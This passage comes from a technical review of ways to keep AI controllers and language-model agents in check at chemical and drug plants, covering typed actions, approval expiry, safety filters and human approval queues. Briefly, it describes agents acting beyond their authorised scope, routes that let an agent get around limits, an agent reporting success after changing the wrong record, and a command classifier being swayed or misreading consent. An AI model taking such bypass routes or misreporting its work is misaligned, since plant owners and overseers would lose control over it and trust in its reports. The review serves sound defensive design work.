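At the chemical plant in Yokkaichi, the main limit was how much equipment the AI could operate. In the 35-day run that Yokogawa (2022) announced with JSR, then the plant's owner, the AI operated only two valves, and the plant kept its separate safety instrumentation. In the earlier trial, operators had entered the AI's suggestions by hand, so they could compare its choices with their own before it took over.

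In its July slide presentation *From Automation to Autonomy*, Yokogawa (2026) reports that the program needed only 30 to 40 learning cycles and has run stably all year round. Learning this quickly saves engineering time, but it also means the program encountered few unusual situations in training, so the main reason to trust it is its record in the plant.

The method has since spread to other processes. Chemical Processing's *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025) lists energy savings in heat and steam management and shorter fermentation times in food production. It also describes a lightweight agent that connects to a plant's existing control system through OPC, a common industrial communication standard. That should make it easier to keep existing limits, provided the control system still checks what the agent sends. *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning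 in control of a chemical plant*, a sponsored article in Control Global, presents Yokkaichi as a practical blueprint for other plants. Most of this evidence comes from Yokogawa or from coverage it paid for.

The strongest recent result for data centres comes from China. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller trained on records of past operation, so that it did not have to experiment on live equipment. In 2,000 hours of tests at a working data centre, it saved 14% to 21% of the cooling energy and violated no safety or operating limit. That is encouraging, but the tests covered only 83 days. If violations occur independently at a constant rate, a clean record of this length cannot rule out, at 95% confidence, a true rate of one every four weeks. Operators might accept that rate for a minor temperature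 limit in a data centre, but a reactor's pressure limit would need far stronger evidence or, better, a separate safety system.

Other teams have reduced the risk by keeping early training or testing away from live equipment. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) says the company trained its controller in a simulator because learning on the live site could have caused unsafe temperatures. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for liquid cooling, proposes widening an AI's authority in stages. The AI first runs in "shadow mode", where software logs its decisions and compares them with those of the existing controls but does not carry them out. It then controls a non-critical part of the plant under supervision before it gets broader control.

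Shadow mode would suit a drug plant well. Before approving any limit, the quality unit could see how often the AI would have hit it. However, shadow mode cannot show how the process would have responded to the AI's commands, because they never reach the equipment.

There is still little published experience. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that "deployment evidence has not kept pace with algorithmic sophistication". Most of these trials aimed to reduce energy use, with quality or comfort as a constraint. A drug maker would care more about how well the limits worked than about the savings, but the reports cover the limits in less detail.

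### A software agent's request, step by step

Some AI systems change records, orders or recipes instead of valve positions. An agent built on a language model might receive the message "give batch 1042 a bit longer in the dryer". A numerical range is not enough here, because the agent could pick the wrong batch, use an outdated recipe or act for someone who has no authority. With bounded actions, the request would go through five steps:

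1. **Typed action.** The agent cannot write to the recipe database. It fills in a fixed form with the name of the action, the batch number, the new drying time and the unit. Software rejects the form if a field is missing or has the wrong type of content.
2. **Permission.** The software checks whether the person for whom the agent is working may change this setting on this batch.
3. **Current state.** The software checks that the batch is still in the dryer, that the recipe version is current and that the new time is within the approved limits.
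4. **Decision.** The software allows the action if everything is in order. It holds the action if something is missing, such as a moisture reading, and escalates it if someone with more authority has to decide. It denies an action that nobody may take, such as altering the original record of a finished batch.
5. **Execution.** A separate component checks that the decision still stands, writes the new value and logs the result.

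The component that writes the value, not the model, holds the database password or key. If the model misreads the request or reads a document containing a malicious instruction, it can still only submit a form.

Two 2026 papers develop this design in detail. Sohail and Haider (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy for Enterprise AI*, use typed actions in a business system for customer records. The application defines each action's fields and the permission it requires. The software shows the agent only the actions open to the current user, and checks permission again at execution in case it has changed. If the permission check fails with an error, the software leaves that action off the agent's list.

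Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, focus on approvals that go out of date. In their example, an AI agent that handles insurance claims may approve those below $5,000, and it approves one for $4,800. Before the payment goes out, a new estimate puts the loss at $7,200, which requires senior review. The approval was valid when the agent gave it, but the payment should no longer go through.

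Their solution separates approval of an action from an allowance, which is permission to carry it out now. The controller records every fact and rule version the decision relied on. If any of them changes, the controller cancels the allowance and decides again. Changing the fact back does not revive the old allowance, because the log still shows the earlier change. The last check and the action must also form a single uninterrupted operation, so that no new fact can arrive between them.

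An agent in a drug plant can also act on an outdated approval. For example, the quality unit approves a raw material lot on Monday, the lot fails a retest on Tuesday, and on Wednesday an agent orders it into production based on Monday's approval. Checking the lot's status when the agent places the order would prevent this.

### What the two tests found

Sohail and Haider gave an agent 25 tasks, many designed to provoke errors. They ran each task once with the full set of checks and once with the permission filter, validation and confirmation step switched off.

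| Result | Checks on | Checks off |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Unsafe changes | 0 | 2 |
| Ambiguous requests that the agent queried | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Average time for a routine action | about 6.0 seconds | about 4.5 seconds |

Both unsafe changes affected the wrong customer. In one scenario, a user asked the agent to update "John's" phone number when there were three Johns. With the checks off, the agent picked one and reported success. The application's own security could not catch this because the user had permission and the data were valid. With the checks on, the software found three matches and asked which one the user meant. A drug plant could have the same problem with two lots of one material or two strengths of a product, as in the case of the AI that checked a batch against the wrong limit document.

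The agent also completed more tasks with the checks on, partly because the software identified which fields were missing. The bare system returned only a general error, so the agent had to guess. This is a good argument for precise error messages, but it may not hold for other systems.

The test had only 25 tasks, so finding zero unsafe changes is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to 11%. Sohail and Haider argue that checks enforced by code do not need repeated trials, since they do not depend on what the model does. This is fair for the permission filter, as long as its code is correct, but it does not apply to the detection of ambiguous requests, which failed in one case out of four. They chose a small OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to show that the safety came from the surrounding software, which is sensible because checks enforced by code should work the same with any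 model.

Bhadane and colleagues tested their design on 42 scripted cases with no live agent. In 15 of them, a later event invalidated an approval. The controller identified all 15, holding 14 actions before they took effect and reversing the consequences of the other one. The comparison system, which the researchers had built never to recheck an approval, caught none. They acknowledge that an ordinary check at the moment of action could detect many of the same changes. Two of the four authors appear, from their email addresses, to work for a company in this field.

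The more useful result may be that the share of actions sent to a person rose from 5 in 43 to 14 in 43. A similar rise at a plant could soon overload its reviewers, which affects how the plant should design the step where a person decides.

### How limits fail

A limit that is too wide gives no real protection. Engineers can easily make this mistake by copying the range from the equipment manual. A feeder may be able to run at twice its target speed, for example, which is far more than the product can tolerate. Limits can also become too wide when engineers expand them because the AI has performed well. Gamble and Gao planned to expand the AI's operating range as the technology matured. In a drug plant, each expansion would need its own justification and approval, because good performance in the old range is weak evidence of good performance in the new one.

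Limits can also be too tight. At the two sites where Luo and colleagues worked, the limits sometimes conflicted and left the AI no permitted action, so control went back to the usual rules. The team also found that the limits barred the AI from sensible actions that had been taken under the usual rules. Building managers could easily judge whether a particular situation was acceptable, but they had never had to write down every limit in advance. The team corrected the limits with Trane, which supplied the building controls.

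Drug makers already have more of their limits in writing, though many of those documents were written for experienced operators who could fill the gaps. A plant that logs each blocked command and the limit that blocked it can change the wrong limit after a few needless stops, when staff may be tempted to loosen all of them.

A limit on a measured value also depends on the sensor's accuracy. In one case, the water supply had an upper limit of 45°F, and a sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the main reading to exactly 45°F. This was correct if the main sensor was accurate, but if it was reading low, the water was above the limit while the record showed compliance.

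Harmful sequences of actions are harder to exclude than single harmful actions. Suppose an agent in a warehouse may clear a hold on a lot, transfer stock between lots and create a shipping order. Each action has a legitimate use, but together they could send untested product to a pharmacy. Twelve permitted actions allow 1,728 possible sequences of three, too many to review one by one. Sohail and Haider mention software called Agent-C that enforces a required order of actions, such as logging in before reading data. Limiting the outcome is often simpler. If the shipping system blocks any stock that the quality unit has not released, it matters much less which actions led to the shipping order.

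Cumulative limits can fail when changes are tracked poorly. If two agents may each raise a feeder by 5% and each has its own counter, the feeder can end up more than 10% high. Each feeder should therefore have one counter that includes every agent's changes. The counter should also keep its value through a restart, or the software may treat the drifted value as the new starting point.

The most basic failure is a route that bypasses the limits. Staff may be able to change a feeder's speed from the control room, an engineering workstation, a maintenance laptop or the feeder's own panel. If the limits apply only to changes made from the control room, an agent that can run programs on the workstation can exceed them without breaking into anything. Bhadane and colleagues exclude such bypasses from their guarantee because "no layer can intervene on what it never sees". The risk is practical, since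 AI developers disclosed several cases in 2026 in which agents had acted outside their authorised scope.

The plant therefore has to list every route by which anything can change the equipment or its records. It can then remove the agent's access to all but one, and put the limits as close to the equipment as possible, as the accelerator staff did with their gateway. New routes tend to appear later, for instance when a contractor installs a remote connection. Software can look for them by comparing the feeder's own log of changes with the changes the controller allowed. A change that appears only in the feeder's log came by another route, and someone needs to find out which.

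## Filters that check each command before it runs

Whether a setting is safe can depend on where the process is heading. Suppose a plant lets an AI run a reactor's heater at up to 70% of full power, and the contents must stay at or below 80°C. At 50°C, 70% power is harmless. At 78°C and rising, the same setting pushes the temperature over the limit. The plant could cap the heater at a level that is safe even at 78°C, but warming up would then take much longer. A safety filter is software that avoids this trade-off by checking each AI command against a model of the process, using the latest readings, and changing or replacing unsafe commands.

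Process plants particularly need these filters. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) explains that the plants typically need limits met at every step, both while an AI is learning and afterwards. Standard training methods mostly aim to meet limits on average, once learning is over.

### The safe set

A filter needs more than a temperature limit to determine when to act. In *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the states a system is allowed to be in from a smaller safe set. For every state in the safe set, there must be an available series of commands that keeps the process inside the set from then on.

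Suppose a reactor has a limit of 80°C, full cooling takes two minutes to work, and the temperature climbs by 1.5°C a minute in the meantime. At 78°C the reactor is within its limit, but it is already outside the safe set because it will reach 81°C whatever anyone does. The edge of the safe set is 77°C at this rate of rise, but would be 79°C if the temperature were climbing by only 0.5°C a minute. The filter therefore has to use the rate of rise as well as the temperature.

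Engineers can calculate the largest possible safe set by working out every state from which failure is unavoidable, a method called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. The standard version divides each variable into a grid, so the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) puts the practical limit for exact calculation at six variables, which give a trillion combinations at 100 grid points each. For larger systems, engineers usually accept either a smaller set that they can prove is safe or an approximation without that proof.

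### Switching to a trusted controller

The Simplex architecture pairs the AI with a simpler controller that engineers have verified. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about 20 years earlier and describes it as a design for process control. At each check:

1. The AI proposes a command.
2. A decision module works out whether the trusted controller could still keep the process safe after that command.
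3. If it could, the command goes through. Otherwise the trusted controller takes over.
4. Once the process is safe and stable again, the module can return control to the AI.

The module needs a margin because the process keeps changing between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set it, which is to multiply the fastest possible rate of change by the time between checks. If the temperature can rise by at most 2°C a minute and the module checks every 30 seconds, the margin is 1°C.

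The trusted controller can be ordinary. *A Theory-Guided Advanced Regulatory Control Synthesis for Cooling-Limited Exothermic Semi-Batch Reactors* (2026) describes one that combines feedback loops with fixed tables and limits, updates every second, and uses no prediction model. An engineer can inspect such a controller far more easily than a neural network, but proving that it keeps the reactor thermally safe would still require a verified model of the reaction.

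Some good backup controllers are too complicated to verify beforehand. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to check the backup's behaviour while the system runs instead. In one case study, this method prevented collisions between F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks that occasionally gave unsafe commands.

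The main drawback of switching is rough control. Wang and colleagues point out that the system can flip back and forth between controllers if the AI keeps pushing towards the boundary. On a tablet line, this could cause repeated swings in feeder speed, each of which disturbs the blend.

### Removing actions that break a rule

Shielding suits processes that move through distinct steps. Engineers write a rule, such as "the vent must be open whenever the heater is on", in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and time. Software combines the rule with a simplified model of the plant and works out which actions could lead to a violation. During operation, the shield removes those actions from the AI's options.

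The shield can check a command's effects several steps ahead. Suppose a pump must run for three minutes once it has started, and the receiving tank has room for only two minutes of flow. The shield blocks the start command, even though the tank would not overflow until the third minute.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) proposed the method and says its main weakness is that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) says most shields assume that engineers know how the system responds to each action, which they seldom do. The shield in that paper accepts a range of probabilities for each response and plans for the worst case, which guarantees that the safety rule holds with at least a chosen probability. If that probability is 99.9% per batch, a plant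 making 1,000 batches a year could still expect up to one violation a year.

### Making the smallest change

A control barrier function measures how far the process is from its limit. For the reactor, the simplest choice is *h* = 80 − temperature, which is positive below the limit and zero at it. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) gives the condition that each command has to meet when the filter checks at regular intervals:

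*h*(next) ≥ (1 − *γ*) *h*(now).

Here *γ*, a number above 0 and no greater than 1, is the share of the remaining margin that the process may use before the next check. At 74°C the margin is 6°C. With *γ* = 0.25, at least 4.5°C must be left at the next check, so the next temperature may be at most 75.5°C. If the model's prediction can be wrong by 0.5°C, the filter has to aim for 75.0°C or less.

Suppose the model predicts that each percentage point of heater power above 20% adds 0.05°C by the next check. The AI requests 70%, which would bring the reactor to 76.5°C. The filter picks the closest setting that meets the condition, which is 50% if the model is exact and 40% with the allowance for error. A request for 35% would pass unchanged. If the AI controls several settings at once, the filter finds the smallest overall change by solving a small optimisation problem at every check.

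A smaller *γ* makes the filter more cautious, as the highest permitted temperatures show for a reactor that starts at 74°C with an exact model:

| Checks since 74°C | *γ* = 0.1 | *γ* = 0.25 | *γ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.6°C | 75.5°C | 80°C |
| 2 | 75.1°C | 76.6°C | 80°C |
| 3 | 75.6°C | 77.5°C | 80°C |
| 10 | 77.9°C | 79.7°C | 80°C |

*Predictive Control Barrier Functions for Discrete-Time Linear Systems with Unmodeled Delays* (2025) gives a one-line proof that the reactor stays within its limit. After *k* checks, *h* is at least (1 − *γ*)ᵏ times its starting value, so it cannot become negative if it starts at zero or above. The condition also helps if the reactor is already over the limit. At 82°C, *h* is −2, so the next value must be at least −1.5, which means the reactor must cool to 81.5°C or below.

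All this depends on there always being a command that meets the condition. With the two-minute cooling delay, 80 − temperature is a bad choice of *h*, because it allows 78°C with a fast rise. Subtracting the rise expected during the delay gives a better one:

*h* = 80 − temperature − 2 × (rise in °C per minute).

At 77°C and 1.5°C a minute, this is exactly zero, which matches the edge of the safe set.

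Finding a good *h* is difficult for a complicated process, but a predictive safety filter works without one. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act on the physical world, describes how the filter simulates each proposed command, then searches for a backup plan that respects every limit and ends in a state known to be safe. If the filter finds such a plan, it can run the command and store the plan. If not, it can continue with the plan it stored at the previous check.

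Some machines have an obvious safe end state. For the simulated car in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, it is standing still. A tablet line can usually stop too, since the product is still in the plant. But a reactor keeps reacting after its feed stops, so its backup plan has to include cooling it afterward.

### When the assumptions fail

The proofs are about a model of the plant. They hold in the real plant only if the model's error stays within a known bound, the sensor readings are correct, the filter responds in time and the fallback works.

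A small model error can add up. If the filter does not allow for an error of 0.5°C per check, the reactor can lose that much extra margin each time. The overshoot is then at most the error divided by *γ*, according to a result in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025). Here that is 0.5/0.25, or 2°C, so the reactor could reach 82°C. Allowing for the error prevents this, but the filter would then require cooling above 78°C, so the AI could not hold the reactor any closer than 2°C below the 80°C limit.

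Equipment can also change until the error exceeds its bound. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) simulates a reactor in which deposits gradually reduce heat transfer. The cooling valve opens further to compensate until it is fully open, after which only a lower feed rate can hold the temperature. A filter whose model still described a clean reactor would then be inaccurate, and it could no longer fall back on extra cooling. The valve position gives early warning, so the plant could take the AI off control once the valve is more than, say, 80% open.

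Some filters adjust to their own prediction errors. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) describes simulation tests of a filter that switches to its safe controller earlier when its recent predictions have been poor. It had fewer violations than a filter with a fixed threshold, but its guarantee is only soft. It adjusts only after errors occur, which may be acceptable for slow fouling but not for a sudden loss of cooling.

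A faulty sensor defeats the filter without any sign of trouble. If the thermometer reads 5°C low, the reactor is at 79°C when the reading is 74°C. The filter allows the reading to rise to 75.5°C, which puts the reactor at 80.5°C while the log shows a comfortable margin. Outdated readings have a similar effect. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) reports that updating the positions of moving obstacles at every control step gave robots over 43% fewer collisions than analysing the scene once at the start.

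Computing time matters less in most plants than in robotics. The filter in *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) takes 0.32 to 0.46 milliseconds per decision, while solving the full control problem takes 12 to 35 milliseconds on average. Either is fast enough for a reactor that warms over minutes, but a plant has to plan for the slowest response and for a failure to respond. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that Simplex is safe only if the decision module and the safety controller run in every cycle, and an operating-system fault can crash either one. This is one reason a filter cannot replace a separate shutdown system.

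The process can also cross a limit and come back between two checks. *Control Barrier Functions for Cyber-Physical Systems and Applications to NMPC* (2021) deals with this by calculating how far the process could move in the interval and tightening the condition by that amount.

Finally, there may be no safe command left. *Physical AI* notes that, close to a limit, a filter's optimisation problem can have no solution. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter heavily corrected an untrained driving AI, but steering errors still built up and ended the early runs. Engineers have to decide beforehand what the filter does in this situation, and test that response.

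### A language model running a distillation column

The most relevant recent experiment for process plants took place entirely in simulation. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, had a language model set the purity targets for a standard simulated column every five minutes. Conventional controllers then adjusted the flows to meet those targets. Before a target took effect, a gate simulated the next 30 minutes and tested the result against nine limits on purity, liquid levels and flows. If the result broke a limit, the gate kept the last target it had accepted.

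After a 20% increase in feed, the ungated model sometimes began to use the column's drifting purity as the new target, and did so in six of ten runs at one operating point. The accumulated purity error in the worst run was 11.5 on Rosenthal's scale without the gate and 0.77 with it. The gate made the language model much less harmful, but a conventional predictive controller was still the better choice, scoring about 0.38 across a wider set of similar tests.

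The gate missed the start of the drift because each early target looked safe for the next 30 minutes, and only the series of targets was harmful. By the time the gate stepped in, the last accepted target had already drifted. The gate then blocked the model's attempt to return to the correct purity, because the simulated path required a negative flow. The gate limited the damage, but changing one line of the model's instructions eliminated the failure in ten runs.

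Across the main test, the gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals:

| Effect of the block | Number |
|---|---|
| Replaced an off-target proposal with the correct purity target | 318 |
| Replaced the correct target with itself | 221 |
| Ended the run, as there was no earlier target to fall back on | 51 |

In 534 cases, the trigger was the column's specification, which was set exactly at the upper purity limit, so even a tiny overshoot counted as a violation. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first decision because purity was about 0.05 percentage points too high, which wasn't dangerous. A drug maker could cause the same problem by setting a target at the edge of its permitted range, and would probably think the filter was at fault.

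Rosenthal reports that the gate caught every violation, but explains that this is true almost by definition, because the same simulation determined what counted as a violation. The gate's model was also unusually good because it was a copy of the simulated column and lacked only information about future changes in the feed. A real column would differ from its model in many other ways.

The experiment also gives a reason to be selective about where to use such an AI. Without the gate, the language model had just over a third of the predictive controller's error when moving the column to its target from an unusual starting point, but about ten times as much error as the controller when holding the column steady against disturbances.

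### Results from robots and other controllers

Robot experiments give clearer figures for violations. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts a barrier filter between a robot arm and a model that turns camera images and plain-language instructions into movements. In tests built from 1,600 simulated episodes, it reports that obstacle avoidance improved by more than 50%. The robot also completed nearly 10% more tasks, perhaps because collisions often cause failures.

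Their proof assumes that the software has correctly identified the obstacle and enclosed all of it in a simple shape, which is hard to do with a camera system. A later method, *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026), builds the barrier into the robot model's planning and does better than a filter that checks single actions. On the same set of tests, it avoided collisions in 82.8% of episodes and completed 81.6% of tasks. About one episode in six still included a collision, which would be unacceptable if the obstacle were a person.

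A filter can also keep a robot safe but leave it stuck. *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) concludes that the software must also guide the robot back to its task after it avoids the nearest obstacle. The equivalent in a plant is a filter that holds a reactor at a safe 76°C when the reaction needs 79°C.

Filters work better where engineers have a good model of the system. In *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations*, learned controllers broke limits in 0.6% to 7.0% of episodes without a filter and in none with one, under the conditions the filter was designed for. Even 300 episodes without a violation would be compatible with a true violation rate of up to 1%. The first version of the filter accepted a new plan only if the plan passed a strict cost test, so it used just 4.4% of the AI's proposals on a robot arm.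 A looser test raised this to 97.1% and still met the conditions for the proof that the arm reaches its goal.

Tests on real equipment are scarcer. In *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026), a filter corrected a human driver on an oval track, with each calculation taking about 3 milliseconds. It slowed the car before the bends instead of intervening only at the track edge. This is good evidence that a predictive filter can run on a physical machine, but a car's motion is easier to model than most chemistry.

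A plant can also screen a controller before it runs. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) stress-tests trained controllers on simulations of a paper machine and a chemical plant, then approves, rejects or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the process. It approved or rejected 88.6% of controllers, and 4.4% of those it approved were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative. Approved controllers therefore still need checks while they run.

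### Planners and local rules

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review, argues that filters do not by themselves cover learned planners or a site's own rules. A filter needs the action, the state and the limits in a form it can calculate with, but a learned planner may produce a route, code or a plan in words. The filter also assumes that the estimated state is correct, and it accounts for restricted zones and working procedures only if somebody has turned them into limits. Or's proposed additional check authorises an action only if the evidence on all of these points is good enough, and records why.

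Or's example is a warehouse robot moving at 1.2 metres a second, which needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a margin. Something blocks its view, so it can detect only 0.8 metres of clear floor. A controller with an out-of-date map would accept the command. Or's check would refuse it for lack of evidence, even if the aisle were empty.

The review contains no experiments, and Or runs a company, STATE16, so his claims need comparing with other people's results.

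The point about the form of the action is the least convincing for a plant. Rosenthal restricted a language model to two numbers, and Hu and colleagues filtered a model that works from images. An AI in a factory eventually has to change a setting to carry out any plan, and a filter can check that setting. But the drifting column supports part of Or's case, because the early targets passed individually and the gate intervened only after the column was already drifting. A longer simulation would not necessarily have helped, since the language model made a new decision every five minutes and the gate could not predict the next one.

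A filter is only as good as its information about the state of the process, as the thermometer that reads 5°C low and the assumptions in Hu and colleagues' proof both show. Plants can reduce this problem with a second, independent instrument, but that check is outside the filter.

Or's argument about local rules is half right. A shield can enforce many of them once someone has written them down. *Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) gives laboratory examples, such as waiting for a device to cool before anyone handles it. Other rules depend on facts that no process model contains, such as whether a material lot has passed its retest, but the permission and status checks described for software agents already cover those rules. The check that Or proposes would, he says, combine existing methods rather than replace them. He has not shown that one common layer would work better than several separate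 checks.

If an AI at a drug plant runs the tablet line from the record for the wrong strength of the product, a filter will miss the error, just as an interlock would. Catching it requires comparing the record with the order.

Or also suggests measures that would make filters easier to compare. One is the share of unsafe actions that the filter stops before they take physical effect, so late blocks don't count. Another is the share of safe actions that it interrupts. A plain count of blocks would be misleading because it would include 221 interventions by Rosenthal's gate that changed nothing.

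## Human approval before an action

A filter can check a command only against facts and limits that somebody has given it. An experienced supervisor may know more, for instance that tablets cracked the last time the plant used a particular supplier's powder. An approval gate uses this knowledge by holding an action until an authorised person accepts or rejects it. How much harm this prevents depends on how soon and how carefully that person reviews the request.

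### Approving, handling exceptions and supervising

A plant can have a person approve every action, approve only the exceptions, or supervise the AI with the power to stop it. In one mode on the syringe line, a person accepted or refused each proposed change. When people approve only exceptions, the AI acts alone within its limits and requests approval for anything outside them. At Yokkaichi, the program moved the valves itself while operators supervised, and they could ask to switch it off.

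*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) contrasts the human in the loop with a person "on the loop", who monitors and steps in on exceptions. The second term covers two arrangements with different timing. If exceptions have to wait for approval, a wrong action has no effect until somebody accepts it. If the supervisor sees the action only after it has started, they have to notice the problem, decide what to do and stop the action before it causes harm. If the drug feeder is running 20% fast, the supervisor has 90 seconds to save the product, which is not much for someone watching several screens.

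The same work claims that approving each action is impossible for an agent that plans and acts over a long task, but this depends on how often the agent acts. A person can approve three recipe changes a shift but not 8,640 feeder adjustments a day. Many working systems run only a few steps at a time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, of which 68% ran at most ten steps before a person intervened.

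*The Role of Humans in the AI Age* (Stockton, Staib and Heitmann, 2026) describes a finer scale for drug makers, with five stages of autonomy from an ISPE guide. At stage 2, a person decides on every output. At stage 4, the AI decides and calls a person when its input or output is outside a specified range. The paper places AI that reads radiology images at stage 2 and automated visual inspection at stage 4.

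### The parts of an approval gate

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) analysed 59 papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons, most of them for software work. Fifteen of the products pause to ask for approval. They recorded what the user approves and at what level of detail, what triggers the pause, which answers are possible, what information the user sees, and how the product limits the number of requests. They relied on public documents, so they may have missed some features.

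Their scheme has no category for who may approve an action or when an approval expires, perhaps because the person approving a coding agent's actions is usually the developer using it at the time. A plant with three shifts and a quality unit has to decide both.

Suppose the AI on the tablet line has raised the compression force from 12 to 12.6 kilonewtons, the most its cumulative limit of 5% allows. The tablets are still too soft, so it submits a request to raise the force to 13.2 kilonewtons.

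Here the limit triggers the request for approval, so the AI cannot avoid asking. Some products in the survey instead let the agent decide to ask when its confidence is low. Low confidence is useful as an additional trigger but poor as the main one, because an AI that is confidently wrong won't ask. For example, the agent that checked a batch against the limits for another strength had no reason to report low confidence.

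The reviewer then needs enough information to disagree. In the products that Wang and colleagues examined, the most common request was to approve a single command, often shown as one line of raw text or without context. More informative displays, such as a side-by-side view of changes to a file, were used for rarer kinds of request. For the tablet press, a useful screen would show the present and proposed force, the limit that stopped the change, the total movement since the last laboratory result, and hardness readings directly from the tester.

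The approver should probably see the AI's explanation last, if at all. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or blocks commands from its programming agent, Claude Code. The developers hide the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they cannot sway it toward a bad decision. When the developers included the agent's messages and the results of its commands, the classifier did worse on their test set. This evidence is about a model, but a person under time pressure may be just as easily swayed by a fluent explanation.

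The approver must have both the authority and the knowledge to refuse. An operator might approve a force of 13.2 kilonewtons if the master record allows it, but the quality unit decides on changes to the record itself. The plant must also prevent the AI from approving its own requests through a borrowed login. If the person who gave the AI its task also approves the result, the approval step can catch a misunderstanding but probably not that person's own mistake. *What is "Human-in-the-Loop"?*, from the GMP training organisation ECA, adds that the draft European rules would have manufacturers monitor operators' performance in this role as in any other manual process.

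It is easy to misjudge what an approval covers. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions drawn from real sessions. In most of the misses that the developers examined, it had identified the danger but treated an earlier, vaguer instruction as consent. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier took this to cover overwriting the project's history. An approval at the tablet press should therefore name the press, the batch, the recipe version and the exact force, and should be valid only once. If the reviewer changes the force from 13.2 to 12.9, the software has to check the new value against the limits.

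Many products also offer an "always allow" button, which turns one approval into a standing permission. Wang and colleagues found only two systems that let users later narrow these permissions. In a drug plant, pressing such a button would amount to changing the AI's limits without involving the quality unit.

Both the request and the approval need an expiry. The controller designed by Bhadane and colleagues covers the approval by cancelling permission when a fact it was based on changes. A request can also become outdated while it waits, because the AI based it on tablets that have since left the press. The plant could let requests lapse after 15 minutes and have the AI submit a new one with current readings.

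Finally, the plant has to decide what happens while a request waits for approval. Holding the force at 12.6 is safe for the machine, but the press keeps making soft tablets, so the line might divert them and stop after a set time. If nobody answers, the request has to be treated as refused. Claude Code works in a similar way. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the user, or shuts down if it is running where nobody can answer.

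### When requests arrive faster than people can read them

Suppose one reviewer needs five minutes for an average request, and so can handle 12 an hour. It seems reasonable to send this person ten or eleven. The standard model of a queue shows why it is not. It assumes that requests arrive at random around a steady average rate, that review times vary widely around their average (an exponential distribution), that the reviewer takes requests in order, and that the queue has had time to settle. With *μ* reviews possible per hour and *λ* requests arriving, the average delay in hours, including the review itself, is

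1 / (*μ* − *λ*).

| Requests per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average delay | Requests that take over 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 5% |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 11 | 92% | 1 hour | 61% |
| 11.5 | 96% | 2 hours | 78% |

The delay grows so fast because the reviewer cannot use idle time to get ahead on later requests. If every review took exactly five minutes, though, the delays at 10 and 11.5 requests an hour would be about 18 and 63 minutes. At the higher rate, the queue also takes days to settle, so a single shift that starts with an empty queue would have delays shorter than two hours, but a production line that runs around the clock would not.

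The model is too optimistic in assuming that requests are unrelated. Four tablet lines running the same AI may all send requests in response to the same new lot of filler. If 20 requests arrive together, the last one gets an answer after 100 minutes.

A proposed action can do no damage while it waits for approval, so the delay has to be compared with how long the process can go without the change before harm occurs. A warehouse that is slowly getting too warm can probably wait half an hour for someone to approve more cooling. At the tablet press, a two-hour delay means 200,000 soft tablets to hold or reject, which is expensive but harms nobody as long as the plant does not release them. A feeder that needs correcting within 90 seconds cannot wait for approval even if the reviewer is free, and neither can a reactor that is losing its cooling. In those cases the plant needs an automatic response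 that a person can review afterwards.

Small changes in an AI's reliability can greatly affect the queue. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. If each system proposed 30 actions an hour to the reviewer in the table, the average delay would be more than four hours for the first and 19 minutes for the second. Stricter checks also lengthen the delay. The rechecking that Bhadane and colleagues tested nearly tripled the share sent to a person, which at 30 actions an hour would increase the delay from 7 to 27 minutes.

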